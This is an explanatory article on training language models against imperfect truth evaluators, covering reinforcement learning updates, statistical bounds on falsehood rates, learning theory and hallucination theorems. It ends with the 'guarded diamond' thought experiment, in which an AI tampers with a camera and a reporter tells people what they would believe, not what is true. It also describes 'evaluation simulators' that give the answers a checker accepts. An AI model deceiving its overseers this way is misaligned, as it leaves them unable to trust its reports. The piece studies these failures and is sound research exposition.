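# Does training a model against an imperfect truth evaluator make it truthful on new inputs?

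## What it means to train a model against a truth evaluator

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It answers a question one word at a time, using a decoding rule to choose each word from these probabilities. The rule might draw a word at random in proportion to its probability, or always take the most likely one. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of existing text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, along with the errors in the text. For example, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) quotes GPT-3, a large model of the time, answering that if you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. The paper argues that a bigger model with the same training would only get better at such imitation.

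One remedy is to train the model further on verdicts about truth. These come from a truth evaluator, a procedure that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict on whether the answer is true. The evaluator may be a person, a fact-checking program, a suite of software tests or a second model. A checker is an automatic evaluator that applies a fixed test. Evaluators pass some false answers (false acceptance) and fail some true ones (false rejection). They can also judge only a finite number of answers, while users will ask the model questions that nobody wrote down in advance. Success in training therefore doesn't establish that the model will answer those new questions truthfully.

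### The training loop

Suppose a model is asked, "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The right answer is 1869; digging began in 1859. The evaluator is a simple program that accepts any year in the opening paragraph of an encyclopedia entry on the canal. The model answers "1859", and the evaluator returns "true" because the paragraph also gives the year digging began. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely it is to give each answer, so that "1859" becomes slightly more likely for this question and similar ones.

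The model samples an answer to a question, the evaluator judges the answer, and training then updates the model based on that verdict. Evans and colleagues added that the sampling needs some exploration. A model that always gave its most probable answer would never produce the alternatives that might score better.

Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler and older method, does not use the evaluator's verdict. A person supplies a good answer, and training raises the probability of each of its words given the words before it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method and its alternatives with one formula. Every update is a weighted sum, over a set of answers, of the parameter changes that would make each answer more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from a prepared collection and every weight is 1. In reinforcement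 learning, the model writes the answers itself and the weight depends on a reward, so a badly scored answer can get a negative weight and become less probable. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which lies between the two, the model writes several answers and learns to imitate only those the evaluator accepts.

A reward needs something to compare it with. A verdict of "true" carries little information on a question that the model always gets right, and a lot on one that it nearly always gets wrong. The established method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward to be expected. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a whole group of answers to the same question, and each answer's weight, its advantage, comes from comparison with the group:

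advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the canal question eight times, giving 1869 four times, 1859 twice and 1875 twice. The checker gives each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected answer 0, as in the version of GRPO that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. It accepts 1869 and 1859 but rejects 1875, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. The update makes 1875 much less likely, but it gives each 1859 the same upward push as each 1869 because the formula uses only the rewards.

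If all eight answers are 1859, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. So a falsehood that the model always tells and the checker always accepts produces no corrective signal. Because advantages depend on the group, developers sample many answers per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, on about 144,000 questions. In the basic form of the method, every word also receives the advantage of the whole answer. If an otherwise sound paragraph passes, a false sentence in it becomes more likely, along with the sentences around it.

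The training program limits changes to the model in two ways. It caps the gain from changing any word's probability sharply in one step, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Developers use such penalties against over-optimisation, which means raising the evaluator's score after real quality has stopped rising with it. The penalty slows this process, but it does not depend on whether an accepted answer is true.

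### Truthful and honest

Nothing in the loop looks at what the model believes. Evans and colleagues separate three properties that everyday speech runs together, each of which must hold for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system is truthful if it is honest and undeluded. Honesty alone is not enough, because a model that mistakenly believes that 1859 was the opening year, and says so, is honest but wrong. A model that gives the answer its evaluator would accept, instead of the one it believes, is an evaluation simulator. It is dishonest, but it still states the truth on every question where the evaluator is right.

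It is debatable whether language models have beliefs at all. Evans and colleagues proposed ascribing to a model whatever beliefs predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. In 2021 they were unsure which beliefs this would ascribe to GPT-3. That was one reason they preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, since an evaluator can check a statement against the facts without examining the model's internals. Their other reason was a loophole they called "strategic delusion". If a false statement earns reward and a separate test enforces honesty, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

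Judging truthfulness requires someone to know what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed a standard that targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of its day could feasibly have recognised as such. They also noted that a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful and honest. Abstention (declining to answer) can reduce a model's falsehood rate to zero while making the model useless, so a low rate means little without the share of questions the model answered.

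### A bound on falsehoods in use

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, fixes the decoding rule, and then gives the model n held-out questions, which come from the same source as the training questions but were not used in training. The evaluator rejects a fraction r of the answers. Four quantities then limit the rate of falsehoods once the model is in use and nobody checks its answers.

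The evaluator either rejects or accepts each false answer, so

P(false) = P(false and rejected) + P(false and accepted) ≤ P(rejected) + P(false and accepted).

The true probability of rejection is unknown, but r estimates it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that r falls short of the true value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

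The last step goes from the test to real use. The total variation distance between two probability distributions, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. "The answer is false" is one such event, so its probability in use can exceed its probability in the test by at most TV. Write a for the share of all test outputs that are false but accepted. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

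**falsehood rate in use ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + a + TV.**

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 held-out answers and the evaluator rejects 2% of them. At 95% confidence, the sampling error is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If 3% of all outputs are falsehoods that the evaluator accepts, the falsehood rate is at most about 6.2%, before accounting for any shift in the questions or decoding rule.

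| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 9,500 | 100 | 9,600 |
| False answers | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The actual falsehood rate in this sample is 4%. The bound of 6.2% is higher partly because it counts the 100 rejected truths as false. Most of the remaining gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when the rate is low. An exact binomial calculation would add only about a quarter of a percentage point for sampling error, but Hoeffding's bound can be calculated by hand.

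*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), which applies the same inequality to a different measurement on language models, lists problems the inequality does not cover: wrong labels, a mismatch between the test set and the intended population, contamination, and repeated selection on the same benchmark. In the formula here, a accounts for the wrong labels and TV for the mismatch, but nothing accounts for the other two. If the test questions leaked into the training data, or if the developer tried fifty versions of the model and kept the one with the best held-out score, the 1.2 points are no longer valid.

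### Accepted falsehoods belong to the trained model

The developer sees r directly. The share a is harder to measure because, by definition, the evaluator did not flag these answers, so someone with better means of checking has to review them. It is a mistake to measure the evaluator once, before training, and reuse the figure.

Suppose that before training, the model answers the canal question with 1869 in 70% of samples, 1859 in 10% and other wrong years in 20%. The evaluator rejects the other wrong years but accepts 1859, so rejections are 20% of outputs and accepted falsehoods are 10%. Training can eliminate the rejections by moving that 20% to either 1869 or 1859, for the same reward. If it moves to 1859, accepted falsehoods rise to 30% of outputs, and a developer who used the old figure would wrongly report that at most 10% of outputs are false. Over thousands of questions, the result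 will usually be a mixture of the two outcomes, and measuring that mixture requires fresh labels on the trained model's own answers. Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, changes the mixture again without changing the model's parameters.

*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model and warns that, as training changes the model, an old reward model may no longer be adequate to supervise it. The paper therefore retrained the reward model on the current model's samples, with 10% of older data mixed in.

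Careful labels are expensive, so statisticians combine a few of them with many cheap verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts from a small set of the target model's own responses that carry both an expert's label and an automatic judge's label, and a much larger set that carries only the judge's. The underlying relation is simple. Let θ be the true falsehood rate, t the fraction of false answers that the evaluator rejects and f the fraction of true answers that it rejects. The overall rejection rate is then θt + (1 − θ)f, and solving for θ gives

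θ = (rejection rate − f) / (t − f).

In the table, t is 25% and f is about 1.04%, so the formula gives the correct 4%. But when the evaluator is weak, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the developer had put f at 0.04%, one percentage point lower, the formula would have given 7.9%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses this by estimating the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the threshold that a model must meet.

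The same caution applies to the 3% in the worked example, which treats a as known. If the figure came from 30 accepted falsehoods among 1,000 carefully labelled answers, a 95% upper limit would be nearer 4%, and the ceiling would rise to about 7.2%. (Two estimates that can each fail 5% of the time also leave only 90% confidence in the sum.)

### The shift term

TV compares pairs of questions and answers, so it grows when users ask different questions and also when the developer changes the decoding rule. Suppose a tenth of the questions in real use concern medicine, the held-out set had none, and everything else is the same. The distance is then 0.10, and the ceiling rises from 6.2% to 16.2%. If instead the questions stay the same but the developer switches from random sampling to always taking the most likely word, the model gives a single answer to each question. If that answer had probability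 0.4 under sampling, the distance for this question is 0.6. For an answer several paragraphs long, sampling would almost never produce exactly those words, so the distance is close to 1.

Once TV passes about 0.94, the ceiling in the example exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer guarantees any level of truthfulness under the new conditions, though the model may still be perfectly truthful.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers a closely related bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 for programs that sort inputs into two classes. (The survey defines its distance as twice the one used here.) According to the survey, nobody can estimate the distance from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and the bound is very loose because the distance ignores the kind of program being tested. Sorting questions into a few dozen topics and comparing the proportions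 gives only a lower limit on TV, because it misses differences within each topic, and the bound needs an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues later replaced the distance with one that counts only differences that a chosen family of classifiers could detect. This distance can be estimated for suitably simple families, and its value depends on the family chosen.

Their bound also has a term for changes in the correct answers themselves. Evans and colleagues give an example of why this term might be needed. GPT-3's answer to a question about the nearest supermarket was that it was on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That may be true for some Americans, but it was false for Evans and colleagues, who were in Oxford. The inequality above handles such cases only if "question" includes the place and date of asking, so that a move from Ohio to Oxford counts as a shift in questions.

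Current theory still uses the loose term because there is no general substitute. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools around an unchanged language model. When users' tasks drift over time, its guarantee of improvement subtracts the accumulated total variation distance.

Experiments are needed to show whether an actual model stays truthful under distribution shift, when its inputs differ greatly from those it was trained on. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a model like GPT-3 would "probably not remain truthful" under such a shift, even after training aimed at truthfulness. A system trained on scholarly questions about politics, for example, might fail on wild Twitter debates or number theory. As evidence they cited UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on a wide range of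 question-answering tasks that still gave false answers to questions playing on common misconceptions. This evidence comes from one model, and they acknowledged that the questions were somewhat adversarial. They attributed the weakness to the limited sophistication of AI at the time and expected more advanced systems to be better at staying truthful across subjects and styles. They also considered a model that declines to answer whenever it detects a shift, but recognized that it would be difficult to catch every shift without many needless refusals.

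### Average case and worst case

Everything in the inequality is an average over some distribution of questions. Evans and colleagues also describe a worst-case measure of how bad the falsehoods are, which an evaluator assesses by searching for inputs that make the system fail. A model can do very well on average and badly under search. If one oddly worded question in a million draws out a dangerous falsehood, a random test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss it, but a user who finds it can ask it repeatedly. This shifts the whole distribution of questions onto one the model gets wrong, so TV in the inequality is close to 1.

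*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, which Hilton wrote while at OpenAI, gives two indicative targets for claims that a model states without hedging. In ordinary use, 99.9% of these claims should not be negligent falsehoods. When AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system try to get a negligent falsehood out of it within ten back-and-forth messages, 90% of them should fail. Reaching the first target implies little about the second. Evans and colleagues doubted that any system like those of 2021 could avoid all negligent falsehoods in the worst case, and suggested the weaker requirement that a system not lie to defend its errors when asked follow-up questions.

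Even the average-case target takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Hilton's 99.9% corresponds to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so supporting it takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. With 300 cases, the test supports only a rate below about 1 in 100.

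*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic works for falsehoods. One widely used test set has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of passing all of them, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The test is much better at distinguishing higher rates. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. Kaur also lists conditions that a larger sample does not help meet, including that the test inputs represent those the model receives in use.

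An imperfect evaluator may reject no answers even when some are false. If it rejects none of 3,000 answers, the rule of three limits the rejection rate to 1 in 1,000, but not the rate of falsehoods that the evaluator accepts. If 3% of answers are accepted falsehoods, as in the worked example, about 90 of the 3,000 would be false.

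## Learning to generate valid answers from a limited number of checks

Checking answers takes time and money, so a developer needs to know how many checks it takes to find a model that rarely gives invalid answers. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) formulated this question mathematically in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. They replaced the fallible evaluator with an oracle that is always right, so the remaining difficulty is the limited number of checks.

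### An oracle and two targets

In their model, a learning algorithm can draw valid examples from a source, p. It can also submit any example to the oracle, including one it made up, to check whether it is valid. "Valid" might mean true, or it might mean that a formula compiles in the typesetting system LaTeX, with the compiler as the oracle. The algorithm also has a class Q of candidate models, each of which is a probability distribution over outputs. In this version, a model produces text without being given a question.

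A model fitted closely to valid examples can still produce invalid output, because Q may contain no model that matches the source of those examples. Suppose the valid examples fill an irregular region of the plane, and every model in Q spreads its output evenly over some rectangle. The model that gives the data the highest probability covers the smallest rectangle containing all of it, and most of that rectangle may be invalid. A model that covers a smaller rectangle inside the valid region misses some of the data but produces only valid output.

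Hanneke and colleagues therefore set two targets. The first uses a loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to examples from the source, and which can never exceed a maximum, M. Let q* be the lowest-loss model in Q that never produces invalid output. The learned model q̂ must satisfy

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q*) + ε₁ and P(output of q̂ is invalid) ≤ ε₂.

Without the loss target, the algorithm could return a model that always outputs the same training example. Finding a model that produces valid outputs is harder than testing a finished one. By the rule of three, about 3/ε₂ checks without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a finished model's rate of invalid outputs is at most ε₂.

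### A needle in a haystack

A learner is proper if it must return one of the models in Q. Suppose every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and a number unique to that model the other half. The source produces only 0s, and only one other number is valid. The examples don't show which one, so a proper learner has to query the numbers one by one. With a million numbers, this takes about half a million queries on average. An improper learner, which may return a model outside Q, can return one that always outputs 0.

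Hanneke and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a more natural class. Each output is a row of d zeros and ones. Each model has a set of positions that it fills at random, and it leaves the rest at 0. The source produces rows with a single 1. A row is valid if it has fewer than d/6 ones, or if all its ones lie in a hidden set of d/3 positions. The loss is the share of the source's rows that the model can't produce.

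The best valid model varies exactly the hidden positions and has a loss of 2/3. To get within 1/(2d) of that loss while keeping invalid output below a quarter, a proper learner must identify the hidden set exactly. Examples from the source don't help, because rows with a single 1 are always valid. The proof uses e^(d/216) candidate sets with so little overlap that each query eliminates at most one. The number of queries needed therefore grows exponentially with d, and also with 1/ε₁, since ε₁ is 1/(2d) here.

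Because the constant is small, the proven minimum number of queries is only about 50 at d = 1,000, but it rises to about 6 × 10¹⁹ at d = 10,000. Faster computers don't reduce this minimum, because the learner lacks information, not computing power.

### How the improper algorithm works

If the learner may leave Q, a polynomial number of queries is enough. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of valid examples from the source, and start an empty list of banned outputs.
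2. Among the models in Q that cannot produce any banned output, find the one with the lowest loss on the sample.
3. Generate T outputs from this model and submit each to the oracle.
4. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the banned list and go back to step 2.
5. After R rounds without success, pick one of the R models at random and filter its output. An output passes only if the model from some later round could also have produced it. Otherwise, substitute an output that is known to be valid.

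The filter makes the algorithm improper. It works because later models have to avoid everything banned in earlier rounds. If a later model could produce a sizeable share of the chosen model's invalid outputs, one of the T checks would almost certainly have found one of these shared outputs, and the resulting ban would have excluded the later model. So each later model lets through less than ε₂/R of invalid output, and together they let through less than ε₂.

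The filter also reduces coverage only slightly. For any valid example, at most one round is the last in which the model could produce it. The filter wrongly blocks the example only if the random choice falls on that round, which has probability 1/R.

Ignoring constants, R is M/ε₁ and T is (R/ε₂) log|Q|, so the total is M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂) queries. If M = 1, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 and log|Q| = 100 (about 10⁴³ candidate models), the algorithm needs 10 rounds of 100,000 queries, or a million in all.

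### When examples alone are enough

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, looked for easier conditions. In one of them, Q contains the source itself and the loss is the log-loss, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to an example. Probability that a model spends on invalid outputs is not available for valid ones, so with enough examples such a model shows a worse log-loss than the source does. Picking the model with the lowest log-loss on the sample then keeps invalid output below ε₂ without any queries. It takes on the order of log|Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂) examples, or 10,000 with the numbers above. (This brings the model close to the source in total variation. Guaranteeing a low log-loss as well requires mixing in a little random output, because a single example that the model considers impossible makes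 its log-loss infinite.)

This result requires that the source never err and that it belong to Q. A model that perfectly fits ordinary web text will reproduce its errors, such as superstitions about broken mirrors. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows how badly a learner can do when the source is not in Q. Suppose statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, along with a finite set of points scattered across the right half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. The source draws half its examples from the true points on the left and half from those on the right, and the scattered points are so numerous that hardly any appears twice, so the examples look the same in both worlds. If Q contains only two models, one uniform over each half, then one is always right and the other is almost always wrong, and the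 learner has to guess which is which.

A learner can also do without queries if we make assumptions about correctness instead of about the source. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied questions that have many correct answers, where the learner sees one correct answer to each training question. They assume that the rule for correctness belongs to a known class R, but let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. Fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood can fail in this setting, but a different method has an error rate of about log|R| divided by the number of demonstrations.

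If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the model may need more demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found that allowing the model two or more attempts and scoring the best reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. For a shortfall of 1%, this is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, before other factors. A user who wants the best attempt still needs a way to identify it.

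### VC dimension and the cost of a filter

In Rittler and Chaudhuri's other easy case, the rule separating valid from invalid outputs is simple. They measure simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

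Rules of the form "accept any year from A to B" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two different years in all four possible ways, but they can't label three in all eight, because a rule that accepts the earliest and the latest must also accept the middle one. For boxes in d dimensions, the VC dimension is 2d, so a VC dimension of 100 corresponds to rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of 50 measurements.

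Facts with no pattern behind them are much harder to learn. For example, if a list gives one proposed birthday for each of n people, and any combination of these claims might be true, then the class of possible rules shatters the list and therefore has VC dimension at least n.

When the dimension is a known number D, a simple algorithm fits a model to the source, generates outputs from it and has the oracle label them. The algorithm then learns a rule that agrees with all the labels and discards any output the rule rejects. This takes on the order of D/ε₂ queries. For D = 100 and ε₂ = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries before constants and logarithms, compared with a million for the general algorithm with log|Q| = 100. The logarithmic factor, ln(1/ε₂), would raise the 10,000 to about 46,000.

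The figure of D/ε₂ also depends on the assumption that well-fitting models produce valid output a constant fraction of the time. If only a tenth of a model's outputs are valid, discarding the rest makes any invalid outputs that the learned rule misses about ten times as large a share of what remains. The rule must then be ten times as accurate, which takes about ten times as many queries.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

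The filter uses a good classifier to improve a generator. Conversely, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model that would make a poor classifier must also generate errors. The theorem concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text, and assumes that the training text has no errors.

Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors. A test consists half of valid outputs from the training distribution and half of errors drawn uniformly from E. The model serves as a classifier by accepting any output to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

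generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted outputs and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the first share. The second share is the probability that training text falls at or below this threshold, which is within δ of the probability that the model's own output does. The model's output at or below the threshold consists of further errors and valid outputs. These valid outputs have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most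 1/|E|.

For questions with answers, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question with a fixed answer format has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so this term is about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday claims must therefore give wrong dates at least 19% of the time.

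When facts follow no pattern, the training data gives an estimate of the error rate. Kalai and colleagues extended a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cover questions and abstentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples, leaving a bound of about 8%, and 1.5 points for a hundred million, leaving about 18%.

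These bounds do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ is large. Predicting text keeps δ small, because if δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted outputs up or down would reduce the loss. Training against an evaluator is free to make δ large. The theorem therefore explains why errors are present before such training starts and leaves open how many of them it can remove. (Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading schemes hold this back by rewarding guesses.)

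### Detecting hallucinations from true statements

True statements are much easier to collect than carefully labelled false ones, so a developer might hope to train a hallucination detector on truths alone. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this can work in an idealised setting with a known list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. An adversary shows the detector the true statements of the actual world one by one, in an order the adversary chooses. The detector can also check which statements a language model can produce. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can produce any falsehood.

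They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had already shown that few collections of worlds allow that.

In one example, only the numbers from 1 to n are true in world n, and every number is true in one further world. The model can produce any number. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually do so, because the actual world could be world 1. The adversary then does the same with 2, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so every number is true, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

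(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and they write that no detector exists for it. That is a mistake, though it doesn't affect the theorem. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on the right number, and the detector can then look for outputs that this number does not divide.)

If the detector sees every possible statement labelled true or false, it can detect hallucination for every countable list of worlds. It can simply report no hallucination until it sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. Finding such a statement may take an extremely long time, so the theorem shows that negative labels are valuable but not how many a developer needs.

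### Learning a verifier of reasoning

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do give numbers. Their verifier reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, and either accepts the solution or points to its first faulty step. They assume that a perfect verifier exists somewhere in a known class H. How many examples the learner needs depends on the kind of training data:

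| Training data | What the learned verifier achieves | Examples needed grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Few mistakes on solutions from the same source | logarithm of the size of H, or its VC dimension |
| Random problems, with all of their few correct solutions | On most problems, accepts the correct solutions and no others | logarithm of the size of H, or its VC dimension |
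| Random problems, with one correct solution out of many | On most problems, accepts no faulty solution and most correct ones | the size of H itself |

Suppose H contains 2¹⁰⁰ verifiers and the developer wants an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. About 7,200 examples are enough with marked solutions. With single correct solutions, the worst case requires on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰.

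The worst case is a class in which each verifier rejects its own small group of solutions and accepts everything else, so a correct solution rules out only the one verifier that rejects its group. More orderly classes avoid this. For example, if there are 100 axioms and each verifier permits some subset of them, there are again 2¹⁰⁰ verifiers. But each correct solution shows that every axiom it uses is permitted, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms.

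A verifier trained on marked solutions is reliable only for solutions like those in its training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that using the verifier can lead a language model to produce other kinds of solutions. If the verifier rejects the model's fourth step, the model will replace the step and try again, perhaps many times, until it has a solution that passes, which may look nothing like the training data.

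*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting solutions arrive in any order, including one that depends on the verifier's earlier verdicts. An expert corrects the verifier after each mistake, and the paper bounds the total number of mistakes. It counts false acceptances and false rejections of steps separately, because a false acceptance lets the model build on an error, while a false rejection often just makes it try again. In some classes, permitting one more false acceptance can prevent arbitrarily many false rejections.

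A good verifier can make a weak model much stronger. If a model proposes a correct next step only 10% of the time, it solves one in ten billion ten-step problems without help. With a perfect verifier and up to 66 tries at each step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. For the imperfect verifiers in the paper, the rate of wrong solutions depends on the number of false acceptances. The paper proves that training a verifier only on recorded interactions between the model and an expert can multiply the rate of false acceptances by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. This happens because the learned verifier's mistakes lead the model to steps that the recordings don't contain.

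### Known classes, fixed sources and perfect oracles

All these guarantees depend on a restricted class of models or rules, and some restriction is unavoidable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a learner that sees members of an unknown infinite set of whole numbers and must produce new members. If the set can be any infinite set, an adversary can always choose the next number it reveals to be larger than every number seen or guessed so far, so none of the learner's guesses are in the set.

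For a neural network, the class is known but enormous. Joshi and colleagues note that for a model with N parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the class's size is at most 32N. For a verifier with a billion parameters, the formula that gave 7,200 earlier now gives 2.2 trillion marked solutions. *DeepSeekMath*, by comparison, trained on about 9 million sampled answers. Networks evidently learn from far less data than you would expect from their parameter counts, so bounds this large neither explain nor guarantee their success. Nobody knows the VC dimension of "true answers to users' questions", but the birthday example suggests that it is very large for some kinds of question.

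Computation is a separate obstacle. Step 2 of Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm finds the best model that cannot produce any banned output, which they treat as a single operation. Ordinary language models give every string a positive probability, so none of them would qualify, and the filter in step 5 would let everything through. A practical version would need a cutoff below which a probability counts as zero. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner sees only random valid examples. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed scales with the VC dimension. But under a cryptographic assumption, the paper constructs a class that no fast algorithm can learn to sample from, even though fitting labelled examples and sampling from any known member of the class are both easy.

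Most of the results also assume a fixed source of questions. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues allows questions but assumes they come from the same distribution in training and in use. The verifiers in the lower two rows of the table can handle unfamiliar solutions, but only to familiar kinds of problem. *Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption for verification, but it limits only the total number of mistakes, which may all fall on the first questions of a new kind.

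The assumption of a perfect oracle is the least realistic. Errors in the training examples can be fairly harmless. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies a learner that sees strings from one of a finite collection of formal languages and must then produce new strings from the same language. For several simple kinds of language, k wrong strings among the examples raise the number of examples needed by at most k times the number of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) shows that with an infinite collection, a single wrong string can make an otherwise solvable problem unsolvable.

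Butoi and Cotterell also show that a few checks can greatly lower their upper bound on the number of examples needed. For ten languages over a two-letter alphabet from one of these simple classes, each recognised by a machine with five states, the bound is 2⁴¹ examples, or about 2 trillion. With five membership queries, it falls to 2²¹, or about 2 million. They assume that every answer is truthful.

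Even rare false rejections can break Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm. In the worked example, each round checks 100,000 outputs, so an evaluator that wrongly rejected one valid output in 10,000 would reject about ten outputs from a perfect model, and the algorithm would permanently exclude that model. The paper's second algorithm allows a set share of invalid output and could tolerate such errors if they were consistent. However, its query bound grows with (log|Q|)²/(ε₁³ε₂³), which is 10¹³ for the same numbers.

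False acceptances do not disrupt the algorithm, which makes them harder to notice. If the oracle always accepts a falsehood, the algorithm never bans it, and every guarantee holds for accepted outputs instead of true ones. The share of accepted falsehoods, a in the earlier inequality, is then added to ε₂. The loss offers some protection because it does not reward falsehoods that the source never produces, but reinforcement learning on verdicts alone lacks this protection.

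## Why a model may learn to predict its evaluator

An evaluation simulator gives the answer that its evaluator would accept. When the evaluator is right, a well-informed honest model gives the same answer, so we can't tell from the verdicts which kind of model training has produced. The two models give different answers later, when users ask about things the evaluator would get wrong.

### The guarded diamond

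*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system operates the machinery in a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its video would still look perfect.

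The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations to predict that video, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to train a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, but this doesn't guarantee that it will answer correctly in the hard cases.

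Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and outputs that conclusion.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
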